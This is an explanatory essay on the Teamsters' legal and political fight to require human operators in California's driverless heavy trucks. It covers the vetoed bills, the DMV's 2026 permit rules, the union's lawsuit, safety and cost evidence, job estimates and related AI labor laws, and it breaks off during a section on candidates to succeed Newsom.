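# The Teamsters' fight against driverless trucks and what it shows about unions and AI

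## What have the Teamsters asked for, and what has happened so far?

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters is a labor union that represents truck drivers and workers in many other industries. Since 2023 it has tried to get California to require a trained person aboard every self-driving heavy truck. The state legislature passed bills requiring this in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In April 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, adopted rules that let these trucks eventually run with nobody inside. In August the union asked a court to overturn the rules.

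Two Teamsters organizations are involved in this dispute. The international union, led by General President Sean O'Brien, pressed Newsom to sign the 2023 bill. Teamsters California, the statewide body co-chaired by Peter Finn and Victor Mineros, brought the lawsuit. It represents over 250,000 people in several industries, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

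Unions usually make workplace rules by bargaining for contracts, which bind only the employers that sign them. Trucking companies with no union drivers don't sign these contracts, and neither do software companies that plan to have no drivers at all. To reach those companies, a union can ask lawmakers to pass a law, challenge an agency's rules in court, or help elect officials who will rewrite the rules. The Teamsters have tried all three in California. In the Teamsters press release on the lawsuit, Mineros promised to continue "in the courtroom, at the ballot box, and into the next administration."

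### How a truck loses its driver

An autonomous truck has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake, accelerate and monitor the road without a person's active control. Companies introduce these trucks in stages. At first, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the system fails. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this test driver as someone in the driver's seat, with the right class of license, who can take control immediately. Next, the company tests the truck with the seat empty. Commercial deployment comes last, although trucks can carry paying freight during testing.

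People stay involved after the driver leaves the cab. A remote assistant can send the truck information or a new task but does not steer it, while a remote driver steers and brakes in real time. If the system cannot continue, it should bring the truck to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

The Teamsters want a human operator mandate, which would require a trained person to be physically aboard while the vehicle operates. This is stricter than a human-in-the-loop rule, which requires a person to supervise, approve or be able to override an automated system. A remote assistant may satisfy the looser rule. California's new rules already provide for remote support, so the argument is mostly about where the human has to be.

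Driverless trucks already run in other states, chiefly Texas. Aurora Innovation, one of the two main companies here, opened a self-driving freight service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. It later added routes linking Fort Worth, El Paso and Phoenix, and another between Laredo and Dallas, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese-language account 铅笔如有神助 (2026) in *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批*. Aurora's 1,000-mile lane has had an observer in the cab, according to a headline linked from Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026).

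The other company, Kodiak AI, began driverless commercial work in January 2025, off public roads in the Permian Basin oil region of West Texas. It had not started driverless long-haul service by September 2026, when Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company still planned to launch it by the end of the year.

### The bills: AB 316 and AB 2286

Assembly Bill 316, the 2023 bill, applied to autonomous vehicles with a gross weight of 10,001 pounds or more. That included many box trucks and larger delivery trucks as well as the 80,000-pound tractor-trailers in the union's speeches. Fox Business' *California Gov. Newsom vetoes union-supported bill to ban heavy-duty driverless trucks* quotes the central clause, which would have barred these vehicles from public roads unless a "human safety operator" was "physically present" inside whenever they were running. The ban would have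 applied to testing, carrying goods and carrying passengers.

The bill required the operator to be in the vehicle, so supervising the truck remotely would not have satisfied it. The requirement also covered testing, so a company that wanted to show it no longer needed the operator would have had to run its driverless trials outside California.

Both houses passed AB 316 by overwhelming majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on September 22, 2023. Legislators can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but Fox Business noted that they had not done so since 1979. The legislature passed the same core requirement again as AB 2286, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

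The union then widened its demand in 2025 by backing AB 33, which LAist described as requiring a trained human operator in any autonomous vehicle that delivers commercial goods to homes or businesses. Because the requirement depends on what the vehicle is doing, it would cover small delivery vehicles as well as trucks. The DMV was already writing its own rules when the bill cleared the Assembly's transportation committee.

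### The rules of April 28, 2026

California had kept heavy autonomous vehicles off its roads by regulation. A 2012 statute required the DMV to write rules for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles, with or without a driver. The department allowed testing with a driver in 2014, driverless testing and deployment in 2018, and light autonomous trucks in 2019, but it continued to prohibit autonomous vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more. As of April 2025, no other state had such an explicit ban, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025).

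The same notice began the process of lifting the ban. The department took written comments for 45 days, held a public hearing in San Francisco in June 2025, and revised the text that December after hearing from companies, local governments, labor organizations and others. It adopted the final version on April 28, 2026. A manufacturer of heavy trucks now has to obtain three permits, one after another.

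| Permit | Who must be in the cab | Autonomous miles needed before applying | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | A test driver in the driver's seat | None on public roads | Two years, renewable |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 500,000 with a test driver, at least 100,000 of them in California | Two years, renewable |
| Deployment | Nobody | A further 500,000 without a driver, at least 100,000 of them in California | Until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up |

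The law firm Covington calculates that these requirements add up to at least 1,000,000 miles before a heavy truck can enter driverless commercial service, including 200,000 in California. Light vehicles need a tenth of the total. An established company may mainly need to add the California miles, because up to 400,000 miles at each stage may come from other states if the manufacturer hands over its records of collisions, hard braking and system failures there. Ten trucks that each drove 500 autonomous miles a day would cover the remaining 100,000 miles for one stage in 20 days, so the mileage alone need not take long for a company with a long record in Texas.

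Besides meeting the mileage requirement, the manufacturer must submit with each application a description of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The evidence must cover five areas: functional safety (what happens when a component fails), the safety of the intended function (whether the system is safe even when nothing has broken), artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. The manufacturer must also document 14 more specific matters, such as how it tests the system, trains remote staff and investigates crashes.

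The company writes this argument itself, and the DMV judges it and may bring in outside experts. This is a stronger check than the federal one, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration only invites manufacturers to publish safety self-assessments and does not approve them. But Covington points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so a good deal depends on how strict the department is.

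The department barred autonomous trucks from moving household goods, oversize loads, hazardous materials and bulk liquids in tankers. Driverless heavy trucks must keep to specified routes. They must also avoid local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fueling stations.

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commercial operator can also lose its permit. The grounds include misleading the department, letting insurance lapse, ignoring requests for information, and any conduct that gives the DMV good cause to find an unreasonable risk. The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if the company has misrepresented safety information, if the driving system is under an open federal recall, or if the trucks present an imminent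 hazard, meaning that someone would probably be severely injured before an investigation could finish. Covington finds that the DMV has similar powers over testing permits.

Short of revocation, the DMV can shrink a company's fleet, hours or territory, or order the company to put a test driver or support worker back in the vehicle. It can issue such an order to a particular company after something has gone wrong, whereas the Teamsters' bills would have required a human in every heavy vehicle from the start.

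### The lawsuit

On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California sued in Alameda County Superior Court by filing a writ petition, which asks a judge to order a public agency to follow the law. The suit is against the DMV and the state's Department of Finance. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) also lists several agencies and their leaders as defendants. The union's main claim concerns an economic study. It also argues that the DMV neglected the danger to other motorists.

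California's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to make some estimate of a regulation's economic effects before adopting it. A "major regulation", one with an impact of $50 million or more, needs a standardized regulatory impact assessment, a much fuller study of whether the rule is an efficient way to carry out the policy. The DMV treated its package as having an impact below $50 million and did not prepare the assessment.

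The department's figure was $5.8 million, about an eighth of the threshold. According to the California DMV notice, this is what manufacturers would spend in the first year to comply with the new data-reporting requirements. It leaves out trucks, depots and wages. Riquelmy reports that the union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, and almost $576 million with indirect costs included. That estimate counts what trucking companies would spend to enter the state, on buildings, autonomous trucks, test drivers and service technicians.

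The two sides' estimates don't really measure the same thing, because the DMV estimated the cost of the paperwork while the union estimated the industry's spending. The legal question is whether spending that a rule permits but does not require counts as part of the rule's economic impact. The DMV and the Department of Finance declined to comment when the union sued, but an obvious argument for their side is that no company has to bring driverless trucks to California, and any company that does expects to profit.

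The union, however, describes the $50 million test as covering costs or benefits, so investment would count as either. The department also wrote in its notice that the rules might create jobs and help businesses expand, which makes it harder to argue that only the reporting costs matter. Industry enthusiasm also helps the union's case. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). If a judge accepts the union's approach in principle, the union still wins even if its numbers are badly wrong, because a little over a sixth of the $288 million would cross the threshold.

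The union overstates parts of its case. It accuses the DMV of asserting that no jobs would disappear, when the DMV's phrase was "unlikely to eliminate jobs in California". That is still a bold forecast for a rule that lets trucks run without drivers, and the short notice gives no reasoning for it. The union's complaint that the public had no meaningful say is also too broad, because there were comment periods and a hearing. It would be more accurate to say that people commented without the study that would have shown them what was at stake.

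Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, calls the case procedural rather than technological, and the remedy the union seeks supports that description. The union wants the judge to set the rules aside, stop the DMV from enforcing them and declare them a major regulation. None of this would require trucks to have a human operator. The DMV could carry out the assessment and adopt the same rules again. In the meantime, the old ban on heavy vehicles would presumably return, giving the union time and perhaps a different governor. A full repeal would also weaken the union's own safety argument, because the same package lets police cite autonomous vehicle companies for moving violations and expands what those companies must report.

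### The first permits

The lawsuit did not stop the DMV from issuing permits. Within days, Aurora and Kodiak had the first ones for heavy trucks, and Kodiak began testing a handful of vehicles, mostly around its office in Mountain View. These permits cover only the first stage, so the 25-mile-per-hour restriction applies and, for now, each truck must have a safety driver behind the wheel, as the Teamsters want.

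The trucks are nonetheless doing commercial work. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026) reported that Kodiak and the carrier DTL Transport began hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles in September 2026, with a safety driver aboard. Miles that the system drives on runs like these can count toward the 500,000 Kodiak needs before it may ask to remove the driver.

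The DMV had not answered the petition in court when NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported the filing in August. As of December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a ruling, or of a permit letting either company run a heavy truck in California with nobody aboard.

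## Does a required human operator protect safety, jobs or both?

The mandate protects jobs by removing most of the reason to buy a driverless truck. A trucking company saves money on automation mainly by no longer paying a driver. It can also run the truck for longer, because federal rules let a freight driver drive for up to 11 hours and then require 10 hours off duty, while a driverless truck has to stop only for fuel, inspections and repairs. If the limits on driving hours still apply to the person aboard, the truck must stop when that person has to rest.

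Regulators might count time spent watching the system as rest, which would let the truck keep moving. The California bills at least provided for a fully qualified driver. Under *California AB 316* (2023), the operator had to meet every federal and state qualification for the vehicle, "whether in automated or nonautomated mode".

Much of the cost of running a truck goes to its driver. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's nonprofit research body, put the average cost in 2025 at $2.336 per mile (ATRI, 2026). Drivers received $0.818 of that in wages and $0.210 in benefits, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026). The truck itself cost $0.283 per mile, at an average of 85,991 miles a year, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026).

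The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that a driverless truck covers twice as many miles each year for the same annual truck payment. It leaves out the costs of the driving system, remote staff and extra wear.

| Cost per mile | Ordinary truck | Driverless truck | Automated truck with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator | $1.028 | $0 | $1.028 |
| Truck purchase or lease | $0.283 | $0.142 | $0.283 |
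| Everything else | $1.025 | $1.025 | $1.025 |
| Total before the cost of automation | $2.336 | $1.167 | $2.336 |

Removing the operator saves a trucking company about $1.17 per mile, half its total cost, and almost nine-tenths of the saving is the driver's pay. If the operator stays, the company saves nothing and still has to pay for the driving system. Safer driving wouldn't offset much of that expense, because liability and cargo insurance cost only $0.106 per mile.

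The operator's pay comes to about $88,000 per truck each year, but the mandate doesn't guarantee the operator that much pay or a union contract. A company could argue that watching a truck drive itself is easier work and should pay less.

### Can a person watch a truck that drives itself?

Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who wrote both bills, argued that a human aboard could respond to unexpected situations and emergencies (California Assembly Committee on Transportation, *AB 2286*, 2024). But people are bad at watching for rare events. Psychologists have known this since they studied radar operators in the 1940s, and they call the loss of attention over time a vigilance decrement.

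McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 studies of people supervising partly automated cars. Earlier research on monitoring had found that performance falls mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. When a parked van suddenly pulled out in one of the driving experiments, people who had been supervising the automation reacted more slowly than people who had been driving. In another study, 22 drivers on a real highway responded more slowly to a vibrating signal when the automation was on, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants' hazard detection rate "declined precipitously" during a 40-minute simulated drive.

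The evidence is mixed. Eighteen of the 20 studies in the review used simulators, and some found no significant effect. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) followed the daily driving of commuters for six to eight weeks. They were told to leave the automation off one day a week for comparison. Their fatigue did not rise significantly when they used the automation. But the cars issued more warnings as the weeks went on, which the researchers took as a sign that drivers were becoming more relaxed about the system.

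Attention matters because a driver needs time to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. An earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature had found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. At 55 miles per hour, California's limit for large trucks, a vehicle covers about 220 feet in 2.72 seconds and 1,600 feet in 19.79 seconds. These times start when the vehicle requests a takeover, and the system makes no request if it fails to detect a hazard.

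Most of this research is about ordinary drivers whose cars rely on them as a backup. A truck designed to run with no one aboard should stop by itself when it can't continue, and a professional operator may be more disciplined than a commuter. But professionals get bored too. In a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, 43.8% of driverless-taxi test operators said they felt bored and tired after an hour.

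The committee's analysis of AB 2286 cites a death in Tempe, Arizona, as evidence that autonomous vehicles are dangerous. The example only weakly supports requiring a human operator, because the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian there in 2018 had a safety operator at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. An inattentive operator is probably still better than an empty seat, unless the company takes more risks because someone is there. But the research gives little reason to think the operator would reliably prevent a sudden crash.

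### What can an operator do after a crash or breakdown?

The safety argument is stronger once the truck has stopped, because the operator no longer has to react within seconds. Truck drivers carry fire extinguishers, and according to the committee's analysis, removing drivers would take many potential helpers off the road. An operator can also talk to police, help an injured person or move a truck that is blocking an ambulance. San Francisco officials reported 92 incidents involving robotaxis over seven months, including traffic jams and blocked emergency vehicles. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after a collision and then drove over a pedestrian whom another car had struck. A person aboard would have had a good chance of realizing that someone was under the car.

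Federal rules already depend on someone being in the truck. The driver of a stopped truck must set out reflective warning triangles within ten minutes, as BriefTea's *US Clears Cab Beacons for Self-Driving Trucks* explains. In October 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration granted a five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons instead. Garner-Bunch's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026) reports that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, questioned the safety of this alternative.

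A driverless truck can use a warning beacon in place of a warning triangle, but it can't put out a tire fire. A company could send a roadside crew, although the crew would take time to arrive. This part of the union's case doesn't depend on how well the truck drives, so it will hold even if driverless trucks crash less often than human drivers.

### Do driverless vehicles crash less?

Waymo's driverless robotaxis appear to crash much less often than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by auto insurers. Companies must report even trivial driverless collisions to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo's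 rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million autonomous miles.

Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The injury result has stayed steady as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in an earlier study of 7.1 million miles.

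Almost none of this evidence concerns heavy trucks. Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Waymo's cars had driven more than 600 times as far. Waymo's human benchmark covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where driverless trucks would do most of their work. A loaded truck also takes longer to stop than a car and does more damage in a crash.

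Aurora has driven too few miles to show much about severe crashes. The committee's analysis of AB 2286 lists 2013 national rates of 77 injuries and about one death per 100 million miles. At those rates, human drivers covering 440,000 miles would cause about a third of one injury and 0.005 deaths. A perfect record over that distance, or over the 500,000 driverless miles that the DMV requires before commercial service, would therefore prove little.

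Automated driving may also improve safety less for trucks than for cars. In 63% of the fatal truck crashes that the committee described, the critical event was something else in the truck's lane or entering it. Officials recorded a driver-related factor for 32% of the truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 55% of the car drivers. Better automated driving might still avoid some crashes that other people cause, but Waymo's percentages don't necessarily apply to trucks.

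Uncertainty is a good reason to keep operators aboard during testing, but a weaker reason to keep them permanently. At $1.028 per mile, operators cost about $103 million per 100 million miles. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million when it assesses regulations. Counting deaths alone, operators would have to prevent seven or eight over that distance to justify their cost, which is several times the number that ordinary traffic causes. They would have to prevent fewer deaths if injuries and blocked roads were also counted. Operators could justify their cost if the driving system were badly flawed, but probably not if the truck were as safe as one with a human driver.

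### Would the mandate ever have ended?

One test of the motive behind the bills is when the mandate would end. A safety rule should lapse once good evidence shows that trucks are safe without an operator, but a rule meant to preserve jobs could stay in place because there would still be jobs to protect.

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* described AB 316 as requiring safety drivers "for at least the next five years". That figure came from a clause requiring the DMV to report to lawmakers on how the trucks had performed and recommend whether to remove, modify or keep the mandate. The report would have been due by January 2029, or five years after testing began if that was later. The legislature intended to hold a hearing next, and the DMV would then have had to wait at least another year before permitting driverless service. It would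 also have needed express authorization from the legislature and the governor.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2286* (2024) kept this process and moved the first date to 2030. With testing starting in August 2026, the department could have taken until August 2031 to report, which would have delayed driverless freight until at least the second half of 2032.

Neither bill would have ended the mandate automatically or set an acceptable crash rate. The DMV had to write the report only if lawmakers funded it, so lawmakers could have kept the mandate by doing nothing. Any evidence from driverless trials would have had to come from other states.

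The bills required the DMV to report on employment as well as public safety, and to consult the state's labor agency about displaced workers and gaps in retraining. The department could therefore have found the trucks safe and still recommended keeping the operators to protect jobs, so the bills were not purely safety rules.

The rules aren't purely about jobs either, since they required yearly data on system failures and a review that could have recommended repeal. Lawmakers also had a safety reason for keeping the final decision. The committee complained that the DMV had expanded robotaxi permits within weeks of serious incidents, and it asked whether the legislature should trust the department to decide when a truck no longer needed a human operator.

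California's 2025 bill on driverless deliveries leans further toward protecting jobs, because its amended text exempts food. A van carrying a parcel is probably no more dangerous than the same van carrying a meal, but the Teamsters represent parcel drivers at UPS, while most restaurant delivery workers are not union members.

### How many jobs are at risk?

The union says that driverless trucks threaten 200,000 employed drivers in California, or about 400,000 drivers counting the self-employed. The California Labor Federation, to which many of the state's unions belong, has used a figure of 250,000. These figures are better read as counts of people who drive for a living than as forecasts of layoffs, because they include local drivers, who spend much of the day in city traffic or unloading, and because the DMV's rules for driverless trucks exclude tankers, hazardous materials and household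 moves.

Academic estimates are lower because they are based on which kinds of driving a machine could do. In *Driverless?* (2018), the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that automation put up to 294,000 long-distance jobs at risk nationwide. He also expected new local driving work, but at lower pay.

Mohan and Vaishnav, in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022), studied a system in which trucks drive themselves on highways and humans drive the city streets at each end. They found that the system could affect up to 94% of long-haul driving hours if it worked in all weather, but only about 10% if companies could use it only in the sunny southern states. California is sunny, so its long-haul drivers are likely to face the change early.

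The speed of automation matters as much to drivers' jobs as its extent. Waschik and colleagues modeled slow, medium and fast adoption for the US Department of Transportation in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (2021). Drivers leave the occupation so often that only fast adoption caused layoffs in the model. For now, few drivers would be affected. Paxton reports that production of Aurora's new trucks should reach 1,000 next year. If each one did the work of two ordinary trucks, they would replace roughly 2,000 drivers nationwide.

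Companies also argue that they can't find enough drivers, and the American Trucking Associations, the main industry group, put the shortage at about 80,000 in 2021. Long hours and time away from home make some of these jobs hard to fill. But employers who are short of workers usually raise pay, and ATRI found that driver pay rose more slowly than inflation in 2025 for the second year in a row. Employment in long-distance trucking remained below its 2024 level. About 10% of trucks had no driver assigned, but ATRI links this to a lack of freight. These figures show that automation isn't filling jobs that companies can't find drivers for today, though shortages could return by the 2030s if freight recovers.

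Some evidence supports the promise of new jobs. Driverless fleets need technicians and remote assistants, and Waschik and colleagues estimated that cheaper freight would raise total US employment by 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year on average. But those jobs would be spread across the economy, and a 55-year-old driver in Fresno may not be able to get one, or may have to take a pay cut.

### What happened with train crews?

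Railroad unions have made a similar argument for decades, and one of them, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, belongs to the Teamsters. Freight trains in the United States usually carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. Railroads wanted the option to run some trains with only an engineer. The unions said a second person made trains safer, and the rule they wanted would also preserve conductors' jobs. A 2015 California law required two-person freight crews. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration adopted a national two-person rule with exceptions.

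The evidence on crew size was thin. When the agency first proposed a rule in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm working for the railroads, compared American and European trains in 2015 and found no sign that a single operator was more dangerous. But *Cognitive and Collaborative Demands of Freight Conductor Activities* (2012), by Rosenhand, Roth and Multer, found that conductors helped engineers stay alert, caught mistakes and dealt with unexpected problems on the track.

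Supporters of two-person crews often cited the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train that its lone engineer had left unattended rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented it. Regulators can evidently require a two-person crew without statistical proof that it saves lives. But because the rail dispute was over a second crew member and the truck mandate concerns the only person aboard, the rail studies are better evidence of the value of help after something goes wrong than of the safety of an empty cab.

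### Is the safety argument a cover for a subsidy?

*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses the union of using safety language "to conceal a labor protection argument". The criticism has force because the mandate works like a subsidy that never appears in a budget. Shippers and their customers would pay about $88,000 a year to keep each operator in a cab, and voters who heard only about 80,000-pound trucks might not realize they were also being asked to support jobs.

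The accusation that the union hid its aim of protecting jobs applies more to its speeches than to its bills. Both bills opened by listing "job security" and public safety as goals, and supporters publicly argued for both goals. A rule can also serve two purposes. Limits on driving hours, for example, keep exhausted drivers off the road and protect the drivers themselves.

Displacement is also a public concern, because towns lose income when drivers lose work and the state may have to pay for unemployment benefits and retraining. The Trucker quoted one participant in the debate who said that drivers could not accept tens of thousands of lost jobs as "collateral damage in the quest for efficiency and safety". Newsom accepted part of this argument even though he vetoed the bills. In his 2023 veto message, he ordered the state labor agency to develop ways of reducing the effect on employment.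 In his 2024 message, reproduced in CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), he described safety, worker protection and jobs as shared aims and said that the sponsors had turned down several rounds of amendments.

That answers the objection that protecting jobs is illegitimate, but it doesn't show that permanently requiring an operator is a good way to protect them. Lawmakers could end the mandate once trucks met a stated safety standard and compensate displaced drivers separately, for instance with a fee on driverless miles that funded severance and retraining. The union would lose something in that trade, because severance ends, while the mandate requires an operator on every trip.

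## What leverage does the union have with Democrats and Republicans?

The Teamsters have much more influence over California's lawmakers than over its governor, Gavin Newsom. In early 2023, the DMV was gathering information for rules that might let self-driving semitrucks onto the state's roads. Newsom's administration would write most of those rules, so the unions went to the legislature. Fortune (2023) reported that their campaign contributions gave them "considerably more influence" there.

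AB 316 passed the Assembly by 69 votes to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Overriding Governor Newsom's veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill had passed with more than enough votes. But Plural Policy, which tracks legislation, lists no override vote before the deadline of March 3, 2024.

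Voting for the bill let Democratic lawmakers please the union with little political risk, because Newsom took the blame for vetoing it. To override him, they would have had to publicly defeat a governor of their own party who could veto their other bills. Even Aguiar-Curry, who wrote AB 316, said after the veto that she was disappointed but hopeful about Newsom's offer to work with the bill's supporters.

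### Why did Newsom veto the bills?

In the *AB 316 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2023), Newsom said the bill was unnecessary because the DMV had held the authority to regulate autonomous vehicles since 2012. He wrote that the department consulted the highway patrol and federal safety officials and could suspend or revoke a company's permit. On jobs, he pointed to a task force on the future of work that his administration had convened in 2019 with the Teamsters and other unions.

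The legislature had given the DMV its authority and could take back just the decision about whether a truck should have someone in it.

Newsom (2024) made a different case when he vetoed AB 2286. He wrote that 35 jurisdictions, including Texas and Arizona, had authorized testing of heavy autonomous vehicles, and that only California actively prohibited them. This is a good argument about competition between states, but authorizing tests doesn't show that the trucks are safe.

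He also cited the DMV's new draft rules, which were open for public comment. The department had released them one day after the legislature passed AB 2286. In a press release from the Teamsters (2024), O'Brien called the rules "a slap in the face to the legislators".

The DMV's draft rules would have limited heavy autonomous trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. The final rules bar them only from most local roads with limits of 25 or less. This loosened one of the safeguards that Newsom had cited as a reason not to sign the bill. An agency can make such a change without a legislative vote, which helps explain why the union wanted its demand written into law.

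### Did lobbying decide the outcome?

Companies lobbied hard against AB 316. *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*, an investigation by The Lever published by 404 Media, found that the industry had spent at least $250,000 by the time of the veto. Waymo spent $80,000 and Aurora $75,000, although some of that money went toward other measures.

Lobbyists also bought a $263 dinner for Dee Dee Myers, who ran the governor's business development office, and one of her colleagues. Three months later, Myers took the rare step of writing to Aguiar-Curry to oppose the bill, arguing that it would stifle innovation and undermine investment in the state's supply chains. Her office also warned the bill would push self-driving companies out of California, according to Fortune's *Bill requiring human drivers for self-driving trucks vetoed* (2023).

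The dinner doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and the office said it had met with both sides. The $250,000 spent was also small given the stakes, since it would pay fewer than three truck operators for a year. The threat to leave was probably more persuasive, because Texas already welcomed the trucks.

After the veto, O'Brien said that Newsom "doesn't have the guts to face working people". Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, called the veto shocking and promised to keep fighting "to make sure that robots do not replace human drivers". Teamsters vice president Lindsay Dougherty had warned beforehand that if Newsom didn't sign the bill, the union would "never let him forget it".

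O'Brien also claimed that 75% of the public supported the bill, according to IoT World Today's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Ban Driverless Trucks*. FreightWaves reported that the Teamsters had publicized a poll in which more than three in four Californians backed the measure. Polls promoted by a campaign should be read with some caution, and people who like the idea of a driver in an 80,000-pound truck may like it less once they hear what it costs. Even if the number was right, Newsom risked little unless the bill's supporters cared enough to vote on the issue. He was also in his last term as governor, so the union could use those votes against him only if he ran for another office.

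### What changed when Newsom needed labor's support?

Newsom at first rejected union-backed AI bills unrelated to trucks. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Newsom said he shared the bill author's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive quoted him. The legislature let this veto stand too, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

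Many people expect Newsom to run for president in 2028, and in 2026 labor leaders told him that their support would depend partly on how he handled nine AI bills. He signed seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

On September 30, Newsom signed SB 947, a successor to SB 7 that the Teamsters co-sponsored. The law bars employers from using AI as the only basis for firing or disciplining someone. If an automated system did most of the evaluation, a person must review and corroborate the decision. Workers have a right to know that the employer used AI and can ask to see the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

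Newsom's ambitions may not fully explain the reversal, since the successor he signed appears to be narrower than SB 7, which also covered hiring and promotion. Still, the unions won much more in the year they tied the bills to his next campaign than in the year before. They also kept some leverage, because a spokesperson for the AFL-CIO, the national labor federation, said it was too early to discuss an endorsement.

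SB 947 is a human-in-the-loop rule, but it doesn't require a company to keep its drivers. A manager could still buy driverless trucks and lay off the people who drove the old ones. SB 951, which Newsom signed the same day, requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI, but it doesn't prevent them.

Some of the other new laws do protect jobs from replacement. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), as the state federation now calls itself, lists one that bars the California State University from replacing faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees to be human. A third requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. In 2024, Newsom also signed bills that protect performers from unauthorized digital copies of themselves.

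So Newsom doesn't object to every rule that keeps a human in a job. But the school and university laws apply to public employers, and one customer service representative can help many callers in a day, while the truck mandate would require a private company to pay someone for every vehicle.

### What have other governors done?

Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat like Newsom, also rejected a human operator mandate. In 2025, he vetoed HB25-1122, which would have required a licensed commercial driver in heavy self-driving trucks.

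Andy Beshear of Kentucky, also a Democrat, sided with the Teamsters in 2024 by vetoing a bill to legalize driverless vehicles. But Kentucky's Republican-led legislature can override a veto with a simple majority, and it did so that April.

The Kentucky law required autonomous vehicles weighing more than 62,000 pounds to carry a licensed driver until July 31, 2026. Companies could remove the driver after that date, whereas California's bills would have left future lawmakers to decide whether to allow that. No state appears to have enacted a permanent mandate.

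### What did Xavier Becerra promise?

Term limits force Newsom to leave office in January 2027, so union leaders pressed the candidates running to succeed him. *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) called the issue a "political litmus test" and reported that several Democrats had signaled they would slow or restrict driverless trucks. When asked whether he would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles, Tom Steyer, a billionaire candidate, answered, "I think that we're going to have to."

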